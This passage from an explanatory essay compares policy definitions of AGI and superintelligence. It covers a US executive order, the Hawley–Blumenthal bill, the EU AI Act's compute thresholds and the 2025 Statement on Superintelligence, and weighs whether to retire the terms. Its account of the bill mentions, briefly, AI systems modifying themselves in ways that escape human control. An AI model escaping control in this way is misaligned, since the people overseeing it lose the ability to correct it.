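Officials use the word in at least two ways. Giella reports that California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to use "SI" only for a frontier language model that has reached, or nearly reached, the "high bar of super intelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, but under the executive order's definition such a ban would cover spam filters, so any bill would need its own definition.

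### Which systems a definition covers

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that operates autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to meet these conditions.

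The bill's definition requires much less ability than Bostrom's, since a system only has to match people in most domains, which many writers call AGI. But the bill also requires agency, which Bostrom leaves out. A brilliant system that only answered questions would be a superintelligence to Bostrom but not under the bill, unless it was easy to turn into an agent, which Gwern's argument about tools suggests would often be the case.

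The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates generality without mentioning AGI. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took ten times as many operations, because its range is too narrow.

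The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate that number before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. But as training methods improve, equally capable models can fall below the threshold. If one model needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations and a later one reaches the same ability with 0.8 × 10²⁵, only the earlier one triggers the presumption. The Commission can still designate the later model, but it must consider more than the amount of training.

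The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last at least until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

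| Definition | Spam filter | AlphaFold | GPT-6 Astra | Superhuman oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" in the executive order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose model in the EU AI Act | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Artificial superintelligence" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | No | Arguable | Only if easy to turn into a self-modifying agent |
| Superintelligence in the 2025 statement | No | No | No | Yes |

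"All humans" in the statement could mean every individual or humanity working together. A system that beat every individual scientist but not a large research institute would be prohibited only on the first reading. This ambiguity does little harm in a public appeal, because the signatories want to stop well short of either point, but it would matter in a statute. The word "development" would also matter, because a regulator would have to decide which training runs to stop before anyone knew what they would produce. Enforcing the ban would probably require a second test, such as a limit on computing power.

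### Whether to retire the word

Some researchers would drop AGI as a goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and others, describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word may assume they have the same aim. Another is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A machine advertised as able to do anything has no normal operating conditions under which engineers can test it. A third trap is the "goal lottery", in which money or luck makes a goal popular whatever its merits. For example, researchers chase top benchmark scores for funding and prestige, even when the scores are a poor guide to performance in real use.

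These are good reasons to say exactly what a system is for, but weaker reasons to stop using the term "AGI". Companies would still chase benchmark scores if nobody used it. The paper also suggests that if researchers need one unifying goal, it could be to support and benefit human beings, but that goal is at least as vague as AGI. And it accepts that contested concepts such as privacy and fairness can be useful. Legislators have written privacy laws without first agreeing on what privacy is, by specifying which data a company may collect and how it may use them.

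Toner argues that the term AGI is "almost useless" because AI has come close enough for the differences between definitions to matter. Her argument depends less on how researchers set goals. One reader of her essay replied that the definitions vary in scope, competence and agency. Three levels of each would give 27 combinations, and people could say which one they meant. This would help with definitions like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's, which combines broad scope with agency. But it leaves out how fast a system learns and what it costs to run, which are central to Chollet's definition and to the Forecasting Research Institute's.

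The usual defense of the term "AGI" is that a vague word can still point people in a useful direction, and it is convenient shorthand in a headline or a conversation. The institute's survey used it as shorthand and attached a detailed definition. The shorthand causes trouble when people repeat the result without the definition. "AGI by 2050", for example, omits both the comparison with a 90th-percentile professional and the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.

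Toner would keep the term "superintelligence", but another of her readers doubted that it would stay useful because misleading definitions were already appearing. The executive order has since added a good example. An American official who writes "Super Intelligence" may now be referring to a spam filter, so anyone who means the older sense has to say so.
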